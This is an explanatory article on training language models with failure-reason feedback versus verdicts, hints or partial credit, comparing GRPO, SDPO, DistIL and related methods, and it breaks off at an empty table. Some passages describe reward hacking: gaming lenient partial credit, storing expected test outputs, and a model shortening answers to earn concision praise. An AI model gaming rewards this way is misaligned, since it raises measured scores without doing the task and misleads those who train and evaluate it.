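# Whether language models learn better from feedback that gives only the reason for failure, without hints or partial credit

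## What kinds of feedback are being compared?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, set the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then train it further on tasks whose results a grader can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model attempts a task, the grader evaluates the attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights to make better attempts more probable. The grader can be a program that runs tests, another language model, or a person.

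When a model's attempt fails, the grader can report only the failure, or it can also state the reason, give a hint, reveal the answer or award partial credit. The policy in question is to state the reason for failure, give no hints about the solution, and award credit only for full success.

### One failed attempt, five responses

In a small arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a model might have to make 42 from the numbers 2, 5 and 8, using each exactly once. It might answer 5 × (8 − 2), which equals 30.

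| Kind of feedback | What the grader returns |
|---|---|
| Verdict-only feedback | "Wrong." |
| Failure-reason feedback | "Evaluates to 30, not 42." |
| Hint | "Multiply the two largest numbers." |
| Answer | "5 × 8 + 2" |
| Partial credit | 0.5 out of 1, for a valid expression |

Failure-reason feedback identifies what was wrong with the attempt but not how to fix it. A hint gives information about how to solve the task without giving the full answer. Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks for an attempt that meets some of the requirements. Here, the expression is legal and uses each number once, so a lenient grader gives it half marks.

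Yao (2026) wrote messages much like these for *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer*, a student project at Stanford that trained a small model on Countdown puzzles. The messages respond to failed attempts with increasing detail. The least detailed reads "The answer is incorrect. Try again." A more detailed one gives the value of the model's expression and the target. The most detailed adds the difference between the two and an instruction to search for a different expression. Yao asked which message was "minimally sufficient" for the model to repair its attempt.

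### Text, score and route

The first four rows of the table are text and the last is a number. A grader can attach any of the texts to any score, so "Evaluates to 30, not 42" can come with a zero or with half marks. The choice of text is therefore separate from the choice between a binary score (1 for full success, 0 for anything else) and a graded one. The reason-only policy limits the text to the reason for failure and uses a binary score.

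The comparison does not specify how the written feedback reaches the model, which matters a good deal. The trainer can put the message in the prompt, next to the failed attempt, and let the model try again. The trainer can also convert the message into a number and use it as the reward, but this loses most of the detail. In a third method, called self-distillation, a copy of the model reads the message and acts as a teacher for the copy that has not read it. In each case, the text needs interpretation. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) builds this into its theory by assuming that the learner does not know in advance how the feedback relates to the goal.

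Published methods combine the three choices in different ways. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a binary reward and, when the model tries again, inserts feedback text into a fixed slot in its reasoning instead of adding it to the prompt. The text contains both an "Issue" and "Fix steps", so the model receives a reason and a hint together. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) sends error messages from running code to a teacher. If either method beats ordinary training, that result alone does not show which choice was responsible. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that the route matters, because it finds that messages from interactive environments contain enough information to improve a model but produce only modest gains under the earlier methods it examined.

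### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

The baseline for these methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model learns by trial and reward, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, for example by evaluating an expression or running a test suite. Training ignores the text of any error message. In the puzzle, the checker computes 30, compares it with 42, and returns a reward of 0.

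A reward of 0 has no meaning by itself. The procedure has to know whether 0 is worse than usual on this task, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, finds out by having the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

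Suppose the model tries the puzzle four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure; their average is 0.1875, whose square root is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Implementations differ. Hübotter and colleagues leave out the division, which gives 0.75 and −0.25.)

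Every token in an attempt gets the same number. If 5 × (8 − 2) was one of the three failures, its opening "5 ×" gets −0.58, even though the correct answer starts the same way. GRPO relies on many attempts to average out such errors.

Now suppose all four attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every numerator is 0 − 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so Li and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) All four advantages are therefore 0, and under GRPO the group contributes nothing to the change in the weights, even if the four mistakes are quite different and one is a single step from the answer.

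How often this happens depends on the model and the task. In Yao's project, a model with half a billion weights made eight attempts at each of 500 puzzles, after preliminary training on worked solutions. It solved about 41 per cent of them at least once, and the other 59 per cent were all-fail groups. Larger models will do better on easier tasks, but they will have the same problem on tasks that are hard for them. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* that the all-fail groups are the tasks at the edge of what the model can do, where it has most to learn.

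The main case for richer feedback, as Hübotter and colleagues put it, is that a model can learn what was wrong with an attempt and not just whether it was wrong. Stanford AI Lab's blog post *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes everything about a cake except that it needs more cherries, but writes down only "4/5", so the baker has to bake many more cakes to find out about the cherries.

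Text feedback is one of several remedies for all-fail groups. Prakash and Buvanesh, researchers at New York University and the Montreal institute Mila, studied a task that their starting model never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did a version with denser rewards. Adding easier instances of the same task to the training set worked without any text feedback.

### Where a reason becomes a hint

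Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) distinguish five kinds of feedback in *LLF-Bench*, a set of test environments for learning from language: the reward put into words, an explanation of a good past action, an explanation of a bad one, a suggestion of what to do next, and a suggestion of what to avoid. For example, "Evaluates to 30, not 42" explains a bad past action, and "multiply the two largest numbers" suggests what to do next. By default, the benchmark provides every kind that an environment supports, but users can switch each on or off.

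The scheme comes from research on human teaching, in particular Shute's *Focus on Formative Feedback* (2008), a review of more than a hundred publications. Shute's list of feedback types is more detailed, with separate entries for the correct answer, the location of an error, hints, and "bugs/misconceptions", meaning an explanation of what is wrong and why. This last type is the closest equivalent to failure-reason feedback.

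A reason for failure can also be a hint. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "This coffee is too hot for me," which states what is wrong and also tells the barista which way to change the temperature. "The temperature is not quite right" gives a reason without a direction. The paper therefore sorts feedback by whether it is directional, which differs from separating reasons from hints because a reason may or may not give a direction. By this test, the message about the puzzle is directional, because it shows that the result was 12 too low.

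Even so, that message reveals little, because the task already included the target of 42 and the model could have worked out the 30 itself. Programming tasks are different because the tests are often hidden. A report that a program returned 2 where the test expected 3 gives a reason for failure, but it also reveals the correct output for that input, so a program could pass the test by storing the number 3. An error report can avoid this. One example from Hübotter and colleagues identifies a division by zero, the line where it occurred and the last input, but doesn't give the expected output.

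Explanations may also contain hints when the critic has seen the solution. Maniparambil and colleagues ask their critic only to quote each faulty sentence and explain the error, which is close to giving only the reason for failure. But the critic has read the reference solution, and an explanation of why a step is wrong can easily reveal the correct step.

Many researchers do not try to separate the reason for failure from hints about how to fix it. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a critique that says the model counted one element twice and then adds "Subtract 1." In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the feedback consists of the erroneous sentence, a short fix and the reference answer. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares a bare verdict, a verdict with the correct answer, and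 a step-by-step evaluation written by a model, and its definition of the last does not rule out corrections. A gain from "critiques" in such work is therefore evidence for a mixture of reasons and hints.

No published work seems to advocate the full reason-only policy. The closest is a design decision in *R$^3$L* (2026), a method in which the model reflects on a failure and retries. For mathematics, the method uses a binary reward and guidance that points out the type of error but deliberately withholds the answer. The paper does not propose this as a general principle, and the reward is graded in two of its other environments, an online shop and a set of science tasks.

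### The argument for stopping at the reason

Partial credit rewards failed attempts, and GRPO magnifies the effect. In a group of four failed attempts at the puzzle, one might be 5 × (8 − 2), which is valid and earns 0.5. Another might be 5 × 8, which leaves out the 2 and earns nothing, as do two attempts that contain no expression. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so although the top reward is halved, the advantages are again 1.73 for the top attempt and −0.58 for the others. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards 5 × (8 − 2) as strongly as it would towards a correct answer, and makes 5 × 8 less likely even though it needs only "+ 2" to be right.

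A better scoring rule could fix this case, but every such rule is a guess about which failures are close to success, and a model in training tends to find where the guess is wrong. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, 2 + 5 + 8 is a valid expression on every puzzle with those numbers, so it would earn half marks whatever the target. A binary reward gives credit only for an expression that equals the target, here 42. Stanford AI Lab argues more generally that denser rewards are hard to design well and prone to hacking, and that they still don't show what went wrong.

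The objection to hints and answers is that the model doesn't practise the difficult part of the task. In the puzzle, that part is finding that 5 × 8 comes within 2 of the target, and a model told to multiply the two largest numbers hasn't done it. A model told only why its attempt failed still has to search for the solution, as it will when it is in use and nobody supplies hints. The problem is clearest with full answers. In *LANPO* (2025), feedback that gave the model access to the true answer raised accuracy sharply during training without a matching improvement on the test.

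The reason for a failure can also be easy to produce. A checker that evaluates the expression can report that it equals 30 without having a solution, but a grader needs at least part of a solution to give a useful hint. Reasons are similarly easy to produce for code that crashes, but much less so for a long proof, where finding the error may be as hard as solving the problem.

### The argument that a reason is too little

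On a hard task, knowing why one attempt failed may barely narrow the search. Three numbers and four operations can be combined into 192 expressions, counting duplicates, and a model can try a fair share of them. With six numbers, there are about 31 million. The feedback "Evaluates to 30" rules out only the expressions that equal 30. Yao similarly suspects that the gap between the result and the target doesn't necessarily show which operation should change, and that the message provides no procedure for searching.

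A capable model may already know why it failed. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of how models respond to successive rounds of feedback, finds that a bare verdict helps Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coding tasks, and attributes this to the model's ability to work out the reason itself. Stating the reason would then add less, while a weaker model might understand the reason and still not know how to fix its code.

Research on people has produced similar findings, though some of them arise because feedback discourages people. In one study that Shute reviews, high-ability students scored best when told only whether they were right, while low-ability students scored best with elaborated feedback. She also reports evidence that beginners do better with direct correction than with gentle guidance. In another experiment she reviews, students who received the correct answer remembered more than students who received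 general advice, but did no better on new problems. About a third of the studies in two large meta-analyses found that feedback made learning worse.

Lastly, a binary reward brings back the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. GRPO's formula uses rewards but not text, so a message that the model reads before a retry can affect the weights only if it helps a later attempt succeed. Li and colleagues regenerate attempts with fresh feedback for up to a fixed number of rounds. If the model still fails in the last round, the task adds zero to the training loss, however accurate the explanations were.

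## How can a stated reason for failure change a model's weights?

"Evaluates to 30, not 42" is a sentence, and a training step needs numbers. The methods that bridge this gap all end in much the same operation. They take some text, work out how the weights would have to change to make each token of it more probable, and multiply that change by a number. In symbols, the update is proportional to

A · ∇ log π(token | context)

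where π is the probability that the model gives the token after the context, ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that raises its logarithm fastest, and A is the number. In GRPO, the text is the model's own attempt, the context is the task, and A comes from the reward. The reason for a failure can enter through any of the three.

### Rewarding a second attempt

The simplest method puts the reason into the context and lets the model try again. Li and colleagues do this only when all eight attempts in a group fail. A critic (GPT-4o in the main experiments) then reads the attempts and writes one message for the whole group, and the model makes eight new attempts with that message in the context. If some succeed and some fail, GRPO's formula works again and the trainer applies it to the new attempts. The trainer excludes the message's tokens from the update, so the model does not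 learn to write the message.

If a message is so good that all eight retries succeed, the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0 again. Li and colleagues then switch to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of each successful retry relative to the failed attempt paired with it. If all eight retries fail, the critic writes one more message before the trainer moves on.

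Another problem is that these updates make a correct answer more probable when the model has seen both the task and the message, but nobody supplies a message once the model is in use. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, rewarded both the first attempt and the retry. Retries improved, but on most tasks the first attempts were no better than after ordinary training. Li and colleagues do report better first attempts, perhaps because their model fills the feedback slot with its own words when there is no critic, which makes use more like training.

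Song and colleagues' remedy is to generate the retry with the message in view and then train the model to produce the same text without it:

(R(retry) − b) · ∇ log π(retry | task)

Here R is the reward and b is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose four first attempts at the Countdown puzzle fail and three of the four retries succeed. Then b is 0, each successful retry gets 1, and the failed one gets 0. The model learns to write 5 × 8 + 2 straight after the puzzle, without first seeing the message.

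GRPO would usually set b to the average reward of the retries. If retries succeed 95 per cent of the time, all eight retries in a group succeed in about 66 per cent of cases (0.95 to the eighth power), and the update is then zero even if the first attempts are all still wrong. If b is instead the average reward of the first attempts, a successful retry produces an update until the first attempts succeed too. With either baseline, the update is zero if every first attempt and every retry fails.

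Strictly, the trainer should also correct for the model having seen the message when it wrote the retry. The correction multiplies the update by the retry's probability without the message divided by its probability with the message. This ratio is a product over tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5 per cent less probable without the message, the weight is 0.95 to the 200th power, or about 0.000035. A few attempts with unusually large weights can then dominate a batch. Song and colleagues got better results by dropping the correction and accepting the resulting bias.

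Retry training takes extra time because the model has to write a second set of attempts, one token at a time, and a checker has to score them. In Li and colleagues' runs, the extra time was greatest early on, when the model failed most often. The method also requires the model to turn a reason for failure into a complete solution at least occasionally.

### Rereading the failed attempt

Self-distillation does without the second attempt. Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The trainer adds the error message to the prompt and runs the same model over the attempt that it has already written. At each position, this gives the probability of every possible next token, now with the message in view. The copy that sees the message is the self-teacher, and the other is the student. SDPO trains the student to match the self-teacher by minimizing

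L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where θ stands for the weights, x is the task, f is the feedback, and y₍<t₎ is the attempt up to token t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

It is zero when they are identical. "Stopgrad" means the trainer treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

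Minimizing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every candidate token:

Aₜ(token) = log [ π(token | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(token | x, y₍<t₎) ]

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes a token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n because Python's ranges stop one short of their end point. The feedback is "Don't include n," which is closer to a hint than to a pure reason because it specifies what to change. Given this feedback, the model's probabilities shift mainly where the range has to change and stay nearly the same in most of the rest of the answer.

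For example, suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.60 and the closing bracket 0.10. With the feedback, these become 0.02 and 0.50. The plus sign's advantage is log(0.02/0.60), about −3.4, and the bracket's is log(0.50/0.10), about +1.6. SDPO makes the plus sign less probable and the bracket more probable, although the model never wrote the bracket. GRPO adjusts only tokens the model wrote, and would give the plus sign the same advantage as `return`.

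SDPO provides a signal even when every attempt in a group fails and the self-teacher cannot solve the task. Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single hard programming problems, one at a time. They kept only problems that at least one of the methods they compared had solved. On 78 per cent of these, the model's initial success rate with feedback in the prompt was zero, but repeated updates still led to solutions on many. The best mechanistic argument for giving reasons is probably that a reason can help by moving a few token probabilities in the right direction, long before it is enough to produce a correct program.

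SDPO sometimes gives the self-teacher more than the reason for failure. When another attempt in the group has succeeded, the self-teacher's prompt includes that attempt as a correct solution. The self-teacher has to rely on the error message only when every attempt in the group has failed.

The extra computation is modest because the model processes existing text, which is much faster than writing new text, and the trainer compares only the 100 most probable tokens at each position, with the rest lumped together. Stability is more of a problem. The self-teacher changes whenever the student does, and training eventually diverged when Hübotter and colleagues left the self-teacher unconstrained. One way they stabilized training was to give the self-teacher a slow-moving average of the student's weights. The method also depends on the model interpreting the message well enough to change the probabilities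 of the right tokens. Small models may not be able to do this, as SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

### Why a better teacher can make the student worse

The reward does not appear in SDPO's loss. GRPO's advantages (without division by the standard deviation), averaged over many attempts, point in the direction that raises the expected reward, while SDPO's advantages point towards whatever the model predicts after reading the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes SDPO's advantages biased with respect to reward, and they accept the bias in exchange for a less noisy signal. If an error message is misleading, or the model misreads it, the student learns the resulting mistake.

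Moving the student towards the self-teacher does not necessarily help, even though the self-teacher has more information and should therefore do better. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows this with a counterexample that has three possible responses. The table shows the same effect with illustrative numbers. Its last two columns give the student's probabilities after one small step under each method.

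| Response | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | After an SDPO-style step | After a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Expected reward | | 0.400 | 0.710 | 0.396 | 0.431 |

An idealized SDPO-style step of size 0.1 multiplies each of the student's response probabilities by exp(0.1 × A), where A is the response's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to one. The advantages are about +1.95 for the excellent response, −3.40 for the mediocre one and −0.07 for the bad one. The mediocre response therefore loses a lot of probability, and rescaling gives much of it to the bad response, which was already quite probable. The bad response becomes more probable even though the self-teacher assigns it slightly less probability than the student did. The student's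 expected reward falls, although the self-teacher's is far higher.

The fall is temporary in this example, because a student that kept moving towards the same self-teacher would eventually match it and earn 0.71. In real training, the tasks, messages and self-teacher keep changing, so the student may not catch up with it. The example proves that a better self-teacher does not guarantee improvement, but it does not show how often the problem occurs.

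Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO treats the earlier part of an attempt as fixed at every token, so it doesn't penalize an early choice for later disagreements that the choice led to. In a two-step problem they construct, the student reaches an expected reward of 1/3 this way, compared with 2/5 under the full calculation. Hübotter and colleagues had already tried a version that includes the missing term and found no measurable gain. This may be because the self-teacher sees the feedback from the first token, so it can directly assign a lower probability to an early mistake if it can connect the feedback to that mistake.

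The proposed alternative, DistIL, adapts DAgger, an older method of imitation learning in which the learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. It replaces the KL divergence with a cross-entropy loss:

−Σ π_teacher(token) log π_student(token)

This raises each token's probability in proportion to the self-teacher's probability for it, instead of using the log-ratio. An idealized step of size 0.1 produces a mixture of 90 per cent student and 10 per cent self-teacher, shown in the last column of the table. The expected reward rises by 0.1 times the gap between the self-teacher's expected reward and the student's, or 0.031. DistIL also restores the blame for early choices. On a coding benchmark, it solved 48.2 per cent of problems, slightly more than SDPO's 46.7 per cent.

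The guarantee assumes small steps, a model flexible enough to move in the required direction, and a fixed distribution of partial attempts. Most importantly, the self-teacher must earn more reward than the student. If it earns less, the same formula predicts that the student will get worse. If both earn nothing, as on most of Hübotter and colleagues' hard programming problems at the start, the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. Agrawal and colleagues trained on mathematics problems that a base model had failed in all of 512 attempts, but the feedback was the full solution, so the result provides little evidence about learning from reasons.

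Adding the reward back is another option. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted sum:

A = λ · A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) · A(SDPO)

With λ at 0.9, the mixture helped the smallest model tested and slightly hurt larger ones. But when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's part is zero, leaving only SDPO's signal at a tenth of its strength. The reward therefore can't correct the bias in these groups, where the reason for failure is the only source of information.

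### Predicting the feedback

In their second method, Song and colleagues make the feedback itself the text to learn. The model receives the task and its own attempt, and the trainer raises the probability of the critique that a judge wrote about that attempt. The loss is

−log π(feedback | task, attempt)

summed over the feedback's tokens. The trainer multiplies this by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual reinforcement learning objective, which rewards both the first attempt and the retry.

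For the Countdown attempt 5 × (8 − 2), the model has to predict the critique "Evaluates to 30, not 42." If it gives the token 30 a probability of 0.05, that token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it adds about 0.7. To predict the number reliably, the model has to evaluate the expression, so it gets practice in checking its work. Verdict-only feedback would teach it only to tell right attempts from wrong ones. The loss treats the attempt as fixed, so training does not favour attempts merely because their critiques are easy to predict.

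A model can still learn from a group in which every attempt fails, because each failed attempt comes with a critique to predict. Song and colleagues argue that this is most valuable when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, reliably estimating even one component of the reward's gradient takes about a thousand attempts. According to their theory, updates based only on reward can also leave large parts of the model's internal representation almost unchanged early in training, while learning to predict feedback can change those parts. The analysis assumes a simplified model, attempts drawn from a fixed distribution, and feedback varied enough to cover the parts that reward leaves almost unchanged, so it is more useful for explaining why the method could work than for predicting how a particular model will behave.

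The prediction step takes little compute because the critiques already exist. Running the judge that writes them can take a lot. Song and colleagues used a model with 235 billion weights to criticize one with 8 billion. They also kept the retries, which add to the compute their full procedure needs.

This method initially demands less of the model than a retry or SDPO, because the model doesn't need to be able to use a critique to fix anything. But it assumes that learning to describe mistakes helps a model avoid them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. After critique fine-tuning, a related method that teaches a model to write critiques, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent when the feedback was brief and coarse. Song and colleagues' model kept practising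 the tasks themselves while it learned to predict critiques, which may be why it avoided a similar drop.

### Conditioning on praise

Luo and colleagues' own method reverses the direction of prediction by putting the feedback before the task and training the model to produce the attempt that received it. For example, given "Evaluates to 30, not 42" and the puzzle, the model would be trained to produce 5 × (8 − 2). After training, the user puts praise, such as "Correct and clear," before the task. They call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy.

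The training objective is ordinary text prediction, log π(attempt | task, feedback), with no reward or advantage. The model that would fit the data perfectly follows Bayes' rule:

π(attempt | task, feedback) ∝ π_ref(attempt | task) · p(feedback | task, attempt)

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the attempts, and p is the probability that the judge gives this feedback to this attempt. Suppose π_ref solves a puzzle 5 per cent of the time, and the judge praises 90 per cent of correct attempts and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Then 4.5 per cent of all attempts are correct and praised, and 9.5 per cent are wrong and praised, so a model that imitates only praised attempts would be right about 32 per cent of the time. In the online stage, the model writes new attempts with praise in the prompt, the judge comments on them, and training continues on the new pairs. Under the same idealized assumptions,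 one such round would raise accuracy from 32 per cent to about 81 per cent.

Under this method, failed attempts change the weights even if every attempt in the group fails. The update makes a failed attempt more probable, but only when it follows the criticism it received. The model seems to learn which kind of attempt goes with which feedback. On 500 mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues measured 68.5 per cent accuracy with praise in the prompt and 17.1 per cent with severe criticism, compared with 63.8 per cent for the original model.

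But Bayes' rule doesn't help with a task the model never solves, because a correct attempt with zero probability under π_ref still has zero probability after any amount of praise. Improvement has to come from generalization, which Luo and colleagues compare to an image generator drawing a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfing separately. Their experiments hardly test this for all-fail groups, because in the first stage of training they discarded every task on which all the attempts failed or all succeeded, and sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt for each of the others.

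The computation is simpler than in reinforcement learning, though the model still has to write attempts and a judge has to comment on them. The praise has to be worded with some care. When Luo and colleagues included praise for concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and wrote even shorter ones. This continued until they removed comments about length.

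A feedback-conditional policy makes the least direct use of a reason for failure. It uses the reason to label the whole attempt, while SDPO uses it to find the tokens that should change. After training, the model is prompted for answers that would earn praise, so the label never appears in its prompt. Feedback such as "Evaluates to 30, not 42" can therefore improve its answers only if what it learns about producing 30 also helps it produce 42.

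## Does a model learn more from the reason than from pass or fail alone?

Programming is convenient for comparing the two because running a faulty program often produces an error message as well as a pass or fail result. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming exercises. GRPO learned from pass or fail alone, while SDPO, their self-distillation method, could also use the error messages. The model solved 27.9 per cent of the problems before training. After 80 training steps, it solved 41.2 per cent with GRPO and 48.8 per cent with SDPO, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. SDPO's lead was clearest on medium and hard problems. Two other reward-only methods, GSPO and CISPO, did no better than GRPO, scoring 40.1 and 41.2 per cent.

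The researchers trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, so these scores measure how well it learned that fixed set. During training, the grader ran a random half of each problem's tests, and for the final score it ran all of them. A program that only stored the answers to the visible tests would therefore fail, but the model could pass by reproducing a good solution it had found during training.

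### Separating the text from the finer credit

Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses text and gives each candidate token its own advantage. To isolate the effect of the text, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over the tokens in an attempt and gave every token that average. Suppose an attempt has four tokens with advantages of −3.4, 0, −0.2 and 0. Each token then gets −0.9, so the update no longer distinguishes the wrong token from the others. But the average still depends on the self-teacher's input, and two failed attempts can get different averages when GRPO would give both zero.

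The averaged version still clearly beat GRPO, and the full version beat the averaged one, so both differences seem to matter.

However, SDPO in this experiment also showed the self-teacher the model's own successful attempts when there were any. On science questions and tool-use tasks, which supplied no error messages, SDPO had only these attempts to learn from. It still averaged 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO, although GRPO scored higher on biology. Part of SDPO's lead in programming therefore probably comes from the successful attempts rather than from stated reasons.

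### What the error messages add

Another experiment varied the information in the self-teacher's prompt. The table shows the self-teacher's accuracy before training, when it wrote its own answers with this information, and the student's accuracy after up to 60 steps of training, without the information in its prompt.

| What the self-teacher read | Self-teacher before training (%) | Student after training (%) |
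|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With only error output as feedback, the student scored 12 points higher than the untrained model and ended close to the 41.2 per cent that GRPO reached at step 80. Error output alone was therefore about as useful as pass-or-fail feedback.

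In practice, a grader that reports reasons also reports whether each attempt passed. These verdicts let the model learn from its own successful attempts without any hint from the grader. The 42.6 per cent is therefore self-distillation's result with verdicts alone, and the 48.3 per cent is its result when the grader added error output. The difference of 5.7 points is probably the best available estimate of how much stating the reason helps, at least for this model and these problems.

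Most of that gain may come from groups in which every attempt failed. In the main runs, the self-teacher received the error output only for those groups. If this experiment followed the same rule, the error messages affected only the groups where pass or fail alone gives no learning signal. The messages barely changed the self-teacher's accuracy before training, so their benefit must have built up over many updates.

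The error output included some correct answers as well as reasons for failure. For a crash, it gave the type of error, the line and the last input. For a wrong answer, it listed failing inputs, what the program returned for each, and what it should have returned. In one example, the program returned 6 and the test expected 22.875. These expected values reveal part of the answer and can clarify the problem. Hübotter and colleagues report no run without them, so the 5.7 points measure the combined effect of reasons and some correct outputs.

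Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt made the student worse. Before training, the self-teacher produced a program with the same error output as the failed attempt 30 per cent of the time when it could see that attempt, compared with 10 per cent when it could not. It seems to have copied the attempt instead of looking for another approach.

### When the model never succeeds

Reasons should matter most on problems that the model never solves. Hübotter and colleagues tested this in runs on single hard problems. On nine of these, the untrained model had less than a 3 per cent chance of producing a correct answer in 64 attempts. They measured how long each method took to find its first solution. Before that, the self-teacher had only error output to read.

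Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the untrained model with no feedback. The comparison most favourable to SDPO is at a 22 per cent chance of success, which it reached with about a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed. The average number of attempts fell only from 2,180 to 1,739, a factor of about 1.2. SDPO was slower than repeated sampling on four of the nine problems, but it solved one that no other method solved.

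In a third condition, the model kept the error messages in its prompt and its weights stayed fixed. It found a solution in 35.6 per cent of cases, worse than sampling with no feedback. Older messages dropped out of the prompt after about a thousand attempts, which may explain some of the shortfall. SDPO's updates may also have helped partly by moving the model away from answers it kept repeating, whatever the messages contained. A run in which every message was "wrong answer" would have tested this, but the comparison did not include one.

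Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, got a much worse result from the same method. They allowed SDPO a single attempt at each problem, so the model had no successful attempts of its own to copy. On FiNER, which involves labelling financial terms in company filings, SDPO was far less accurate with one attempt than with eight. In a blog post about the work, they write that SDPO "largely fails to learn from environment feedback alone."

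Another experiment used Manufactoria, in which the model writes small programs to check whether a row of coloured symbols contains a given pattern. The programming language was unfamiliar to the model, which almost never succeeded at first. The feedback described each kind of failure in detail, but after training with a variant of SDPO, the model still solved only 0.57 per cent of the test problems.

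### Why the results conflict

The most likely explanation is that one experiment tested the model on the problem that the messages were about, and the other tested it on new problems. In the single-problem runs with SDPO, the model made thousands of attempts at one problem and was scored on that problem. Even in the main programming experiment, the model went through all 131 problems about 15 times (60 steps of 32 problems each). Zhang and colleagues showed the model each training problem once, with up to four rounds of updates, and then tested it on different problems. A message that a program returned 6 instead of 22.875 helps with that program, but little of it applies to the next problem.

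With a single attempt, SDPO also had an eighth as much data per step. The smaller amount of data can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy on FiNER without adding attempts. In their method, the model wrote a short reflection after each failure on the likely cause and what would have avoided it. It also kept a playbook of general lessons, which it revised during training. The self-teacher read both. With the full method, accuracy on Manufactoria rose to 35.8 per cent.

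The model in training wrote the reflections, not a stronger model, so the original messages must have contained enough information to learn from. With SDPO, the model adjusts its predictions immediately after reading a message, so it has no chance to work out which decision caused the failure. Writing a reflection gives it that chance, and the playbook carries lessons from one problem to another. But the resulting text includes a correction, so it is effectively a hint that the model derived from the reason, rather than the reason alone.

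Zhang and colleagues also sampled four answers to each FiNER question to see how accuracy changed. With eight attempts per problem and no reflections, SDPO mainly increased the number of questions the model answered correctly all four times. With one attempt and reflections, training did more to reduce the number it always got wrong. These results fit the idea that successful attempts make existing skills more reliable, while explanations of failure help where the model has no success to build on.

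Other differences between the experiments seem less important, though nobody has tested them together. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, with 4 billion weights, and the messages it received about Manufactoria programs were probably less familiar than Python errors. Their self-teacher also changed much more slowly during training, but this is unlikely to explain a near-total failure, because Hübotter and colleagues found that a self-teacher that never changed did almost as well as one that did (48.8 and 49.3 per cent).

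### Learning to predict the response

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, from October 2026, gives further evidence that SDPO uses feedback poorly on new tasks. The models acted as customer-service agents for an online shop in τ-bench and wrote code to operate everyday apps in AppWorld. After each action, they received the software's output, whether an error or an ordinary result. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on tasks outside the training set. A τ-bench task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

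| Training | τ-bench (%) | AppWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
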